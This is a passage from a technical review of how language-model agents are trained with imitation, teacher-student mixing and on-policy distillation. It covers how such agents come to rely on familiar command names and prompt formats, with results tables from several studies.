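| Imitation | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student first, then teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Teacher and student mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

At 4 billion parameters, the mixed method solved about 20 more tasks than imitation, a gain of 4.4 percentage points. If the two results were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, so this gain alone would be weak evidence. But both methods were tested on the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, and the gain was larger at 8 billion parameters. Lauffer and colleagues found a gain of about the same size with different models. Together, these results make a real benefit likely.

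It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from the new states. The imitation data contained only the 684 teacher trajectories that passed the tests. The mixed method drew on five rounds of 512 attempts and kept every attempt that ended in a valid patch, whether or not the patch worked, so it could learn from more trajectories and from tasks that were too hard for the teacher to finish. When both methods trained on the same number of samples, the mixed method reached 26% on 100 of the test tasks and imitation peaked at 20%, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. On-policy distillation is a better control because it used the same number of attempts, filter and learning rate as the mixed method. The low score for reinforcement learning is not a fair comparison because that model trained on only 293 tasks.

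The mixed method also covered fewer of the student's own states than you would expect from its name. The teacher took 100% of the turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in each of the last three, so the student took about 28% overall. Even in the last rounds, the student had only a 0.4⁵, or about 1%, chance of taking the next five turns in a row. A student lost for 29 turns, as in the yamllint example, would almost never appear in such data. The variant that did contain long stretches of student control came second at both sizes. The best results therefore came from frequent small departures from the teacher's path, with a quick return. Long stretches may be less useful because a weak student wastes them, and the teacher then labels states from which the student can learn little.

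### Divergence on the student's own states

Li and colleagues also measured how much student and teacher disagree about what to do. They had the student attempt 100 training tasks and averaged the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence over every token, given the text before it:

D = E[ log π_student(token) − log π_teacher(token) ], with tokens that the student chose.

The Fréchet distance compares the states that two models reach, whereas this divergence compares the choices the models make in the same state. A value of 0.10 means the student's tokens are about 11% more probable under the student than under the teacher, as a geometric average.

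Under imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. Li and colleagues attribute this rise to covariate shift. Under both mixing methods, the divergence fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

Overfitting could produce the same curve. The student trained for three epochs on only 684 trajectories, and its agreement with the teacher may have worsened everywhere. The researchers could have distinguished overfitting from covariate shift by also measuring the divergence on fresh teacher trajectories. Overfitting would raise the divergence there too, whereas covariate shift would raise it only on the student's states.

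### Letting the teacher score the student's actions

On-policy distillation is the main alternative to handing control to a teacher. The student acts alone, and the teacher scores each token the student wrote. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, took the idea from DAgger. They noted that a language model writing word by word is in the same position as a robot acting step by step, and that the teacher can serve as an always-available expert. They tested the method on summaries, translations and arithmetic, with students of 77 million to 800 million parameters and a teacher of about 3 billion. On average, the students improved about twice as much as they did from training on fixed texts.

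The version now common uses the divergence above as a penalty:

1. The student attempts a task.
2. The teacher reads the attempt once and computes the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens.
3. Each token receives the reward log π_teacher − log π_student.
4. A reinforcement-learning update raises the probability of tokens with a high reward and lowers that of tokens with a low one.

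If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 1%, the reward is log(0.01/0.5), or −3.9. If the teacher would have given it 60%, the reward is +0.18. Training takes little compute because the student receives feedback on every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for the whole attempt. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* cites results from the Qwen3 team, whose model solved 74.4% of a set of competition mathematics problems after 1,800 GPU hours of training this way. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours to reach 67.6%.

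The teacher's scores measure what it would write next, which can differ from what would solve the task. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave low scores to the words that started the wrong line of reasoning, but it did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text. Similarly, after an agent opens the wrong file, a careful but useless edit could get good scores if the teacher would also have continued from there.

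Distillation can also only adjust what the student already does. If the student never runs the tests, the teacher's scores can't reinforce that command. With DAgger, the teacher writes the command itself. Li and colleagues add that a weak student's early attempts mostly fail, so much of the teacher's scoring goes to states from which the student is unlikely to recover. This fits their result after about 3,000 training samples, when the model trained with the mixed method solved 20% of the 100 test tasks and the one trained with distillation solved 13%. Distillation also requires the teacher's token probabilities, which companies do not usually release for closed models. Lauffer and colleagues could use Claude as an expert because their method needs only its text.

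A stronger teacher doesn't guarantee a better student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) distilled a 7-billion-parameter model into a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics. Although the teacher had slightly higher scores, the student lost all its gains from reinforcement learning. The same happened when the teacher was the student's earlier, weaker version. The larger teacher had learned from the same kind of data as that earlier version, so its ratings of the student's outputs pushed the student back towards the same behaviour.

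Li, Zuo and colleagues also found that the teacher's scores become less reliable later in an attempt, and that training first becomes unstable at the late tokens. This is a serious concern for agents because their attempts are much longer than a mathematical solution. Two methods address it by using the turn, instead of the token, as the unit of training. One of them, *TurnOPD* (2026), adjusts how many turns the student takes in each attempt and gradually moves towards giving every turn equal weight, regardless of its length. On ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task, it reached a better balance of accuracy and training time than plain distillation.

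Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026) report in *ATOD* that distillation improves an agent quickly but stalls near the teacher's level. They therefore combine it with reinforcement learning, which can go further because it rewards success itself. Their method also gives more weight to turns where teacher and student disagree or are uncertain.

### Why earlier errors lead to more errors

A student may do badly in an unfamiliar state because it lacks training there. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) identified another reason, which is that errors in a model's history make new errors more likely, even on a task it can do almost perfectly.

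The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models tested were almost always right on the first turn. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have an even chance of getting through 69 turns without a mistake, but Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, fell below an even chance within 15. Accuracy per turn declined even though the researchers judged each addition against the model's own previous total, so that one mistake didn't automatically count against every later turn.

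To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, an effect of length alone. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 correct turns, but even their accuracy fell when the history contained errors.

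Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most probable continuation of a text will also continue its own mistakes. Past errors then resemble a spurious cue. In ordinary text, a writer who has made several arithmetical mistakes will probably make more, because the same carelessness causes them all. But when the model itself is doing the adding, its earlier mistakes are no reason for the next sum to be wrong. Ortega and colleagues describe a problem with the same structure, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence about an expert, although Sinha and colleagues did not test for it.

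Models that reason before answering did not show the effect. Qwen3's reasoning versions were as accurate as usual at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to give the right answer rather than the likely continuation. They also don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, and their output shows that they don't refer back to their old answers. Showing other models only the most recent turns also helped, but an agent repairing software still needs what it read 30 turns ago. Asking models to check their earlier answers had mixed results and sometimes introduced new mistakes.

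Adding numbers is very different from repairing software. Sinha and colleagues also examined failed agent attempts that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that errors of this kind played a part in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. These are rough judgements about which failures look similar, because nobody altered the histories to test whether the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

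If this effect matters in software tasks, it helps explain why masking is so important. When the loss includes the student's turns, the model is trained to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake. Masking those turns trains it to follow the same history with a correct action, which weakens the association between past and future errors. Researchers could test this by inserting failed commands into the histories of models trained with and without masking.

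### Learning what one's own actions do

All the methods above need a teacher that can respond to the student's states. The method in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs only existing expert trajectories and access to the environment, with no reward. In each state the expert visited, the student proposes several other actions, carries them out and records what happens. For example, it submits a form with an invalid date and receives an error message. The researchers used these records in two ways.

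In the first, the model learns to predict the result s′ of its own action a in state s by minimising

L = −Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a).

The model then trains on the expert's actions as usual, with the same parameters. In the second method, the model compares the result of the expert's action with the results of its own actions, writes an explanation of why the expert's was better, and trains on both the explanation and the expert's action. If the expert chose a blue shirt for $15 and the model chose a red one for $30, the model might explain that the customer's budget was $20.

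Both improved on imitation in all eight environments the researchers tried, for three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the largest model's success rates in two environments, along with two controls.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Explanations written without seeing any results | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| Preferring the expert's action to the student's | 53.1% | 82.8% |
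| Predicting the results of the student's actions | 58.6% | 85.9% |
| Explanations based on the results | 58.2% | 85.2% |

The controls showed that explanations helped only when the model had seen what its actions led to, and made it much worse when it had not. Marking the student's actions as inferior was not enough either. That training also collapsed after a few dozen steps, so the table gives its best result before the collapse. On ALFWorld tasks in rooms absent from training, learning to predict results raised success from 63.3% to 78.1%, a larger gain than in familiar rooms.

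Because the student chose these actions without an expert's private knowledge, the model learns the probability of s′ given s and do(a), where do(a) denotes an intervention that sets the action to a. This is causal knowledge in a strict sense, but it covers only the immediate effect of an action. Every experiment also starts from a state on the expert's path, so the data contain single mistakes but no long series of them.

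An agent can know what an action does and still choose it for the wrong reason. By trying both actions, a refund agent could learn that approving a refund sends money and that refusing one closes the case, but neither result shows whether the item was damaged. Having the model explain the expert's action could add to the problem, because the model already knows which action the expert took when it writes the explanation. If the case has a priority tag, the model might give the tag as the reason for the refund instead of the damage.

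### Whether better coverage makes a policy use causes

These studies give good evidence that training a student on states it helped to reach makes it more successful. For some spurious cues, though not all, we can also conclude that the student has replaced them with the real reasons for an action.

Suppose an expert programmer quickly finds the faulty file and edits it. In the expert's trajectories, the file to edit is nearly always the last one opened, so a student model can imitate the expert almost perfectly by learning the rule "edit the last file you opened". The rule fails when the student works alone, because it often opens the wrong file first. If a teacher labels those states, it will tell the student to keep searching, which contradicts the rule. Training on the student's own states works against the rule because they include cases where the last file opened is not the one to edit.

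The priority tag in the refund example is different because staff attach it before the agent acts. Whichever states the student reaches, the answers of a teacher that judges by the damage would almost always match the tag, so the student could keep relying on the tag through any number of rounds.

Even for cues of the first kind, a higher success rate is indirect evidence. In Li and colleagues' failure analysis, the share of unsuccessful patches that changed the wrong file fell from 23.8% under imitation to 19.7% under the mixed method. The student may have become better at judging from the code where a fault lies, or it may have learned a better search routine. Part of every method's gain over the untrained 4-billion-parameter model comes from submitting a patch more often. The untrained model submitted one in 52.1% of attempts, and after imitation it did so in 97.6%.

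Neither software study included a direct test, which would present histories in which the suspected cue and the evidence in the code point to different files. Each study also used a single scaffold, the program that supplies the commands and displays their results, for both training and testing. Lauffer and colleagues used SWE-agent, and Li and colleagues used OpenHands. A policy could therefore have depended on the exact names and formats of those commands without scoring lower in either study.

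## Changing the interface while keeping the task

A simple test for this kind of dependence is to rename the commands and leave everything else unchanged. Because the prompt lists the new names, an agent can carry on as before if it has learned what each command does, but not if it has only learned to write "click" at certain points. Gu and colleagues ran this test in 16 environments. Other researchers have changed the layout of the prompt, the wording of individual commands or the locations of objects.

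### New names for the same commands

In WebShop, an agent has two commands, "search" and "click". Gu and colleagues placed a small program between the agent and the store. It replaces the command names in everything the agent reads, and translates the agent's commands back before they reach the store. The new names are synonyms, such as "find" and "press", in one version of the test and meaningless symbols, z1 and z2, in the other.

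The products, the tasks, the scoring and the effect of each command stay the same, and the prompt still describes what the commands do. Several reviewers checked that each synonym kept the meaning and made the task neither easier nor harder. If the agent uses an old name, the program rejects the command and displays the new name.

Changing the names in the interface is a covariate shift, because the agent's state still contains everything it needs to choose the right action. But the names were the same in every training example, so the agent could fit the training data without reading them.

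If s_0 is the score with the original names, and s_1 and s_2 are the scores with synonyms and symbols, the score gap is

Δ = (s_1 + s_2)/2 − s_0.

For example, AgentLM-14B scored 61.2 on WebShop with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols, so its gap is about −57.

A drop in performance does not prove that an agent relied on the old names, because the symbols can also make the instructions harder to understand. In TextCraft, the program replaces the word "inventory" wherever it occurs, so the prompt includes the instruction to "look-up the game z2 by z2", which any reader would struggle to understand. The most informative comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning, given the same garbled prompt.

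### Scores before and after renaming

The AgentLM models are Llama 2 models that other researchers fine-tuned on trajectories from AgentBench, a collection of test environments. The table shows their scores on AgentBench's version of WebShop and the scores of two GPT models that Gu and colleagues used without modification.

| Agent | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
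| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0 |

All three AgentLM models, including the largest, beat the GPT models with the original names and became useless with synonyms. On AgentBench's database tasks, the largest model fell from 42% to 2% with synonyms, while the smaller two did about as well as before. GPT-5-mini failed with symbols, so a model can also fail this test without having trained on these trajectories. The comparison doesn't include Llama 2 before fine-tuning, so it can't separate the effect of the trajectories from the weakness of an old base model.

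The results from AgentGym, a second collection of environments, are easier to interpret. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four newer models themselves (Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion) and tested each one before and after. The table gives the average over the four models in five of the ten environments. "New names" averages the results for synonyms and symbols.

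| Environment | Before training, original names | Before training, new names | After training, original names | After training, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 50.4 | 44.6 | 83.5 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 31.6 | 32.1 | 45.6 | 26.7 |
| WebShop | 16.2 | 12.6 | 86.9 | 76.4 |
| BabyAI | 71.7 | 76.6 | 82.9 | 78.7 |
| TextCraft | 62.5 | 57.5 | 67.5 | 61.8 |

On SciWorld, the trained models lost 21 to 31 points when the names changed, while their untrained versions lost 4 to 7. This is good evidence that training made them depend on the names. Training also taught them something more general, because all four still did better with the new names than their untrained versions did. Between 30% and 46% of the improvement from training remained.

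ALFWorld is the worst case. With new names, three of the four trained models scored lower than their untrained versions. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 46% to 51% with the original names but lowered it from 49.5% to 37% with new ones. A developer who tested only the original interface would have seen the small improvement and missed the larger drop.

On WebShop, however, the newer models kept most of their very large improvement, although AgentLM's score had collapsed in the same store. The choice of synonyms doesn't explain the difference. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) gave AgentLM-7B the synonyms from AgentGym, "find" and "press", and its score in their set-up still fell from 78.9 to 5.5. The newer models were better to begin with and had much more training data for the store (3,930 trajectories against 351). Either could be the reason.

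Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn shortcuts when they have to master many commands from few trajectories. SciWorld, with 26 commands and about 82 trajectories per command, fits this account, but other environments don't. AgentBench's WebShop data had about 176 trajectories for each of its two commands and produced the worst collapse. AgentGym's weather environment had only 16 trajectories per command, yet the trained models lost only about 6 points on average, or roughly one of its 20 test tasks.

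Some of the harm from fine-tuning appears even when the names don't change. Qwen3-14B solved every task in a text maze and the word game Wordle before training, but only 32% of them afterwards with the original names.

### Agents that repeat an invalid command

In one WebShop attempt, a fine-tuned agent tried to click on a filter. The program replied that "click" was invalid and that the agent should use "press", but the agent used "click" again. In an ALFWorld attempt, an agent was told to write "navigate to" instead of "go to", but it still wrote "go to" for its next destination.

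Gu and colleagues found that on SciWorld, the trained models issued between 3.7 and 14.3 commands with old names per task, depending on the model and the kind of new name. The untrained versions of these models issued at most 0.15. Similarly, *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that trained on ALFWorld and then searched SciWorld for countertops and drawers that don't exist there.

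Pretraining can create such habits too. In an environment where agents write database queries, the renamed tag was "sql", which programmers usually put at the top of a block of SQL code. When the new tag was a synonym, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters used the old one 6.9 times per task before any fine-tuning and 0.4 times after.

Agents also repeated failed commands in the original ALFWorld experiments, but there the only reply was "Nothing happens". Here the reply includes the right command, so a lack of information can't be the reason. More likely, agents repeat failed commands because expert trajectories contain few rejected commands to learn from, and each rejection adds another example of the old name to the agent's history.

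### Measuring an agent's preference for old names

To measure reliance more directly, Gu and colleagues offered agents both names at once. The prompt lists each action under its original name and a synonym, says that the two are equivalent, and leaves the agent free to use either. For task k, let n_old be the number of times the agent used original names and n_new the number of times it used synonyms. The Interface Reliance (IR) over K tasks is

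IR = exp( (1/K) · Σ_k log[ (n_old + α) / (n_new + α) ] ).

The constant α, usually 1, prevents division by zero. Suppose an agent uses an old name seven times and a new one once in its first task, then uses each name three times in its second task. The two ratios are (7 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 4 and (3 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 1, and IR is their geometric mean, √(4 × 1) = 2. An IR of 1 means no preference. The researchers ran every test twice, swapping which set of names was listed first, and averaged the results.

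A plain average of the ratios would give too much weight to a few long tasks. In some BabyAI tasks, GPT-3.5 used the new name once and never used the old one, which gives a ratio of 0.5. In others, it used the old name 20 times and never used the new one, which gives a ratio of 21. The plain average of these two ratios is 10.75, almost all of it due to the longer task, while the geometric mean is 3.2.

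Reliance rose most on SciWorld. Before fine-tuning, the four models preferred the synonyms, with scores between 0.22 and 0.88. Afterwards, their scores were between 2.65 and 7.69. On Wordle, the scores stayed close to 1.

The highest score was 15.5, for AgentLM-14B on AgentBench's ALFWorld. There the researchers renamed only the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" that the agent writes before its text, not the household commands. The score depends heavily on α, rising to 29.8 with α = 0.5 and falling to 8.3 with α = 2. An agent that wrote the old labels about 15 times per task and never wrote the new ones would get nearly the same three scores, so 15.5 is best read as a sign that the agent almost never used the new labels.

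WebShop is the most puzzling case because the AgentLM models had their largest drops there, despite reliance scores of 1.00 and 0.93, which suggest little or no preference for the familiar names. But an agent can score 1 for other reasons. One that always uses the name listed first will score 1, because the two orders cancel out. So will one that issues no valid command under either name, since (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1. An agent may also use a new name willingly when the familiar one is next to it in the prompt, but fail when the familiar one is removed. The reliance score measures which name an agent picks when both are available. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will cope when only the new name is available, which is what the score gap measures.

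### Reliance during training

Gu and colleagues also followed Qwen3-8B through eight epochs (passes over the training data) on AgentBench trajectories. On the database tasks, early training raised the score with original names, lowered it with new names and increased IR. Later, the scores with new names recovered and IR fell slightly. The recovery was weaker on tasks that use text commands to operate a computer, and appeared mainly with symbols. In separate runs on SciWorld with two models, the gap remained through all eight epochs.

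A developer who chooses the version that scores best on the original interface may therefore pick one from the stage when reliance is high. The same pattern makes the AgentGym results harder to interpret, because those models were trained for a single epoch. Longer training might have made them less brittle in some environments, though probably not in SciWorld.

### Reinforcement training and the format of the prompt

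Reinforcement fine-tuning alone doesn't remove the problem, because the agent also practises on one interface. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained small models in BabyAI and in a text environment about household chores. They presented the same information (goal, possible actions, observation and inventory) in four formats. The first put each item on its own line, the second reordered the items, the third enclosed them in tags, and the fourth wrote them as ordinary prose.

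Training with the first format raised success on the chores from at most 45% to more than 90% for models with 78 and 780 million parameters. Success then fell by 30% or more in some cases when the format changed, a problem the researchers call prompt overfitting. Larger models of up to 7 billion parameters behaved similarly. The agents chose from a fixed list of actions, so the drop came from worse choices rather than invalid commands.

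The models' internal representations suggest a reason. The researchers compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. In the 780-million-parameter model, the similarity was 0.998 for two different situations in the same format and 0.47 for the same situation in two formats. The figures were almost the same before reinforcement training, so training built a skill on representations that were already sensitive to format.

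The obvious remedy, training with all four formats, made success more even but lower than the best results with a single format. Aissi and colleagues also tried letting the agent act only in the first format and adding a contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of the same situation in different formats and pushes apart those of different situations. They then tested both remedies with a fifth format that was not used in either.

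| Model size | Success after training with four formats | Success with one format and the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| 78 million | 77% | 92% |
| 780 million | 80% | 86% |
| 1.3 billion | 66% | 76% |

The contrastive loss also improved the agent's knowledge of its surroundings. Its accuracy on questions about how many objects were in a given place was 9% before training, 25% after training with four formats and 52% with the contrastive loss. This improvement suggests that the agent learned more than how to ignore formatting.

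Tajdini and colleagues tested newer and larger models, mostly on single calls to software tools. They misspelled the user's request, added misleading tools to the list, or added a cheaper or faster equivalent of the right tool under a new name, which made the tool with the familiar name the worse choice. For Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, reinforcement training raised accuracy from 63.7% to 73.3% on the original tool lists and from 33.9% to 40.6% on the altered ones, so the gap grew from 29.8 points to 32.7. For Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, the gap shrank from 10.2 points to 8.4.

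Almost all of the newer model's remaining gap came from tests in which the user did not ask for a cheap or fast tool, but the scoring still counted the expensive or slow one as wrong. When the user did ask for one, the model scored 84.8%, the same as on the original lists. The gap is therefore much weaker evidence of a shortcut than AgentLM's collapse.

### Replaying a search routine

An agent can memorise routines as well as names. In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how a model fine-tuned on expert trajectories searched for objects in simulated houses. The room layout was similar to that of the training houses, but the objects were in different places. The agent repeated a room order from training in 84.5% of its searches, and more than half of its failures involved such a repeat.

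Following a familiar route can be reasonable. Until the agent sees something informative, it makes sense to try the most likely rooms first, and those may be the same in every house. Fine-tuning also isn't the only cause of the repetition, since only 21% of GPT-4o-mini's action sequences were distinct without any fine-tuning.

Bae and colleagues' remedy leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A separate module keeps a probability b for each place where the object might be, has a language model revise these after every observation, and checks the place with the highest expected information gain:

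IG(a) = E[ H(b) − H(b′) ].

Here b′ is the set of probabilities after action a, and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an apple is equally likely to be in any of four places, H is log 4, or 1.39. Checking one place has a 25% chance of finding the apple, which reduces H to 0. Otherwise, three places remain and H is 1.10. The expected gain is 1.39 − 0.75 × 1.10 = 0.56. If the place checked had only a 5% chance of containing the apple, the expected gain would be 0.20.

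In unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms, plain imitation fine-tuning succeeded in 71.6% of tasks and the new method in 85.3%. In a comparison with simpler versions, random search of unexplored places succeeded in 74.6% of tasks. Using initial guesses about where things belong, without revising them, raised this to 82.8%, and the full method reached 87.4%. Good initial guesses therefore helped more than revising them did, so it is unclear how much the agent's failure to adapt had lowered its success rate.

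### Training data meant to prevent the failure

*Agent-FLAN* (2024) was an early attempt to separate an agent's reasoning from the format of its training data, partly by rewriting trajectories as ordinary chat. It fine-tuned Llama 2 on data from environments including ALFWorld and WebShop. Gu and colleagues note that renaming often hurt Agent-FLAN less than the AgentLM models. In several environments, however, its scores were already low with the original names, including 0 on AgentBench's ALFWorld and 2.5 on questions about a knowledge graph. On WebShop, where it did well, its score fell from 46.1 to 13.6 with synonyms and to 0 with symbols.

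Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o invent thousands of small worlds, each with its own places, tasks and commands, and play both the game master and the player in each. They kept only trajectories in which the player made mistakes, reacted to the feedback and eventually succeeded. They trained their model, AgentRefine, on the player's turns except the mistaken ones.

They then reworded ALFWorld's commands slightly. The table gives success rates for AgentRefine and for Llama 3 models trained on either Agent-FLAN or AgentGym data, all with 8 billion parameters.

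| Change to the commands | Agent-FLAN data | AgentGym data | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 61.9% | 44.8% |
| "clean, cool or heat … with" becomes "… using" | 21.6% | 29.1% | 50.0% |
| "go to" becomes "move to" | 51.4% | 49.2% | 51.5% |
| "take … from …" becomes "from … take …" | 27.6% | 32.8% | 54.5% |
| No space between an item's name and its number | 52.2% | 38.8% | 45.5% |

Replacing a single preposition eliminated two thirds of the Agent-FLAN model's successes, although only three of the six task types use the affected commands. AgentRefine did at least as well with every rewording as with the original wording. But this is not a fair test of whether the method reduces sensitivity to wording, because AgentRefine had never been trained on ALFWorld and so could not have memorized the original commands. Its success rate with the original wording was also well below that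 of the other two models.

Learning from mistakes doesn't seem to explain its stability either. Fu and colleagues trained a smaller version on 8,000 trajectories and another on data without mistakes or corrections. The first averaged 48.5% on ALFWorld across the original wording and the four rewordings, and the second averaged 48.8%, with about the same variation. The version trained on corrections did better in other environments, so corrections may help an agent handle new tasks. The variety of invented interfaces more plausibly explains the stability under renamed commands. The amount of data also mattered, since halving it nearly doubled the variation between wordings.

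Varied interfaces are the starting point of Tajdini and colleagues' method, which adds an explicit penalty for treating equivalent tools differently:

1. Replace every tool name with a neutral one, such as function_01, so that the agent has to read the descriptions.
2. Make a second version of each tool list with new neutral names, a shuffled order and an inferior copy of every tool.
3. During training, penalise any difference between the agent's choices in the two versions, in addition to rewarding correct calls.

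The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)], where p(a) is the probability that the agent chooses tool a in the second version and q(a) is the probability that it does so in the first. If the agent chooses the right one of two tools with probability 90% in the first version but only 50% in the second, the penalty is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. If the probabilities are the same in both versions, the penalty is zero.

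Most of the benefit came from the varied lists and neutral names. They raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on altered tool lists from 40.6% to 54.2%, and the penalty raised it further to 56.1%. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 79.7%, then to 80.7% with the penalty.

The details of the variation matter. When the researchers added only one near-duplicate tool and didn't shuffle the list, they removed the name as a cue but left position as another, and the smaller model learned to choose by position. In tests where the user asked for a cheap or fast tool, the model was right 70.8% of the time if the right tool came before its more expensive or slower equivalent, and 16.5% of the time if it came after.

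The method raised AgentLM-7B's WebShop score from 5.5 to 76.0 when the commands were named "find" and "press". When the researchers gave each command the other's original name, the model scored zero both before and after this training. They therefore keep the neutral names in deployment and use a program called an adapter to translate them.

AgentLM-7B scored 75.7 with this adapter even without the extra training, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.4 it scored when Gu and colleagues renamed its commands z1 and z2. The adapter may accept the old names, which Gu and colleagues' program rejects, and this would hide the agent's reliance on them. If the adapter also rejects the old names, AgentLM's collapse depends on something more specific than unfamiliar names.

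The method has also not yet been shown to help in long tasks. In simulated customer service for a shop, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 57.3 with the original tool list after training with this method, compared with 66.7 after ordinary reinforcement training. It also did worse on every kind of altered list. The difference could be partly chance, because each score on the original list comes from fewer than 100 conversations and each method had only one training run.

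## Transfer to environments not used in training

Renaming an agent's commands does not change its task, but in deployment the task often changes too, and sometimes the whole environment does. Researchers have tested changes as small as a new probability in a familiar problem and as large as a move from a grid world to an online shop. Fine-tuned agents usually gain less from their training as the change gets larger. Reliance on a spurious cue is one of several possible reasons.

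### New parameters in a familiar problem

One of the mildest tests changes a single number. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a made-up energy-management problem. The agent has an energy level from 0 to 9. At each step it either charges, for a reward of −0.02, or works, for a reward of one ninth of its current level. With probability p, charging raises the level by one and working lowers it by one. The prompt does not state p, but it includes two attempts at the same task by an optimal policy.

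The best action can depend on p. Suppose the level is 3 and four steps remain. If p is 0.75, an agent that charges once and then works earns 0.98 on average, and one that works throughout earns 0.83. If p is 0.4, charging first still earns 0.98, but working throughout earns 1.07.

The researchers trained the model on 3,200 tasks with p between 0.5 and 1, then tested it with p between 0.3 and 0.5. The table gives the share of the optimal reward the model failed to earn.

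| Steps in the task | Loss with p as in training | Loss with lower p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 15% | 6% |
| 15 | 15% | 7% |

The agent came closer to the optimum under the shift than without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the shifted tasks may be easier because the energy level changes less often. A model trained on low values of p would be a better comparison, since it would show how much of the remaining 6 or 7% is due to the shift. The two examples in the prompt also come from the shifted task, so the agent doesn't have to rely on its training alone. The losses were small under another mild shift too. An agent trained with energy readings that were right 80% of the time lost about 10% of the optimal reward when the readings were right 60%, 70% or 90% of the time, nearly the same as before.

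### Task types missing from the training data

Standard tests of language-model agents often involve only small shifts. ALFWorld's official held-out tasks take place in new rooms but belong to the same six types as the training tasks. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model solved 94.1% of these held-out tasks after imitation fine-tuning, compared with 89.6% for the scripted expert that had produced its training data.

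In a harder test, agents trained on three types of task (moving an object, cleaning and moving one, and examining one under a lamp) were evaluated on the other three (heating an object, cooling one, and moving two objects).

| Model | Success on the trained types | Success on the other types |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 8 billion parameters | 98.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 86.3% | 21.3% |
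| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, long-context version | 98.6% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 61.6% | 1.6% |

The untrained types are also harder, which accounts for some of the difference. Before fine-tuning, Ministral solved 8% of the tasks from the trained types and none from the untrained types. Its 34.4% on the untrained types after fine-tuning is therefore a sign of positive transfer, though it improved much less on them than on the types it was trained on.

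### From easy tasks to hard ones

Xi and colleagues used reinforcement fine-tuning instead. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in WebShop, TextCraft, ALFWorld, BabyAI and SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine. Before training, they divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how often the 7-billion-parameter model solved them. The table gives that model's scores on hard test tasks, averaged over eight attempts at each.

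| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks alone produced between 64% and 94% of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards, but this order gave the best overall score in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

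Transfer within an environment is weak evidence that an agent doesn't rely on spurious cues. Easy and hard tasks in WebShop have the same commands and page layout, so an agent that relies on those features can do well on both sets of tasks.

### From one environment to another

Xi and colleagues then tested each agent in the four environments where it had not trained. The table gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model.

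| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
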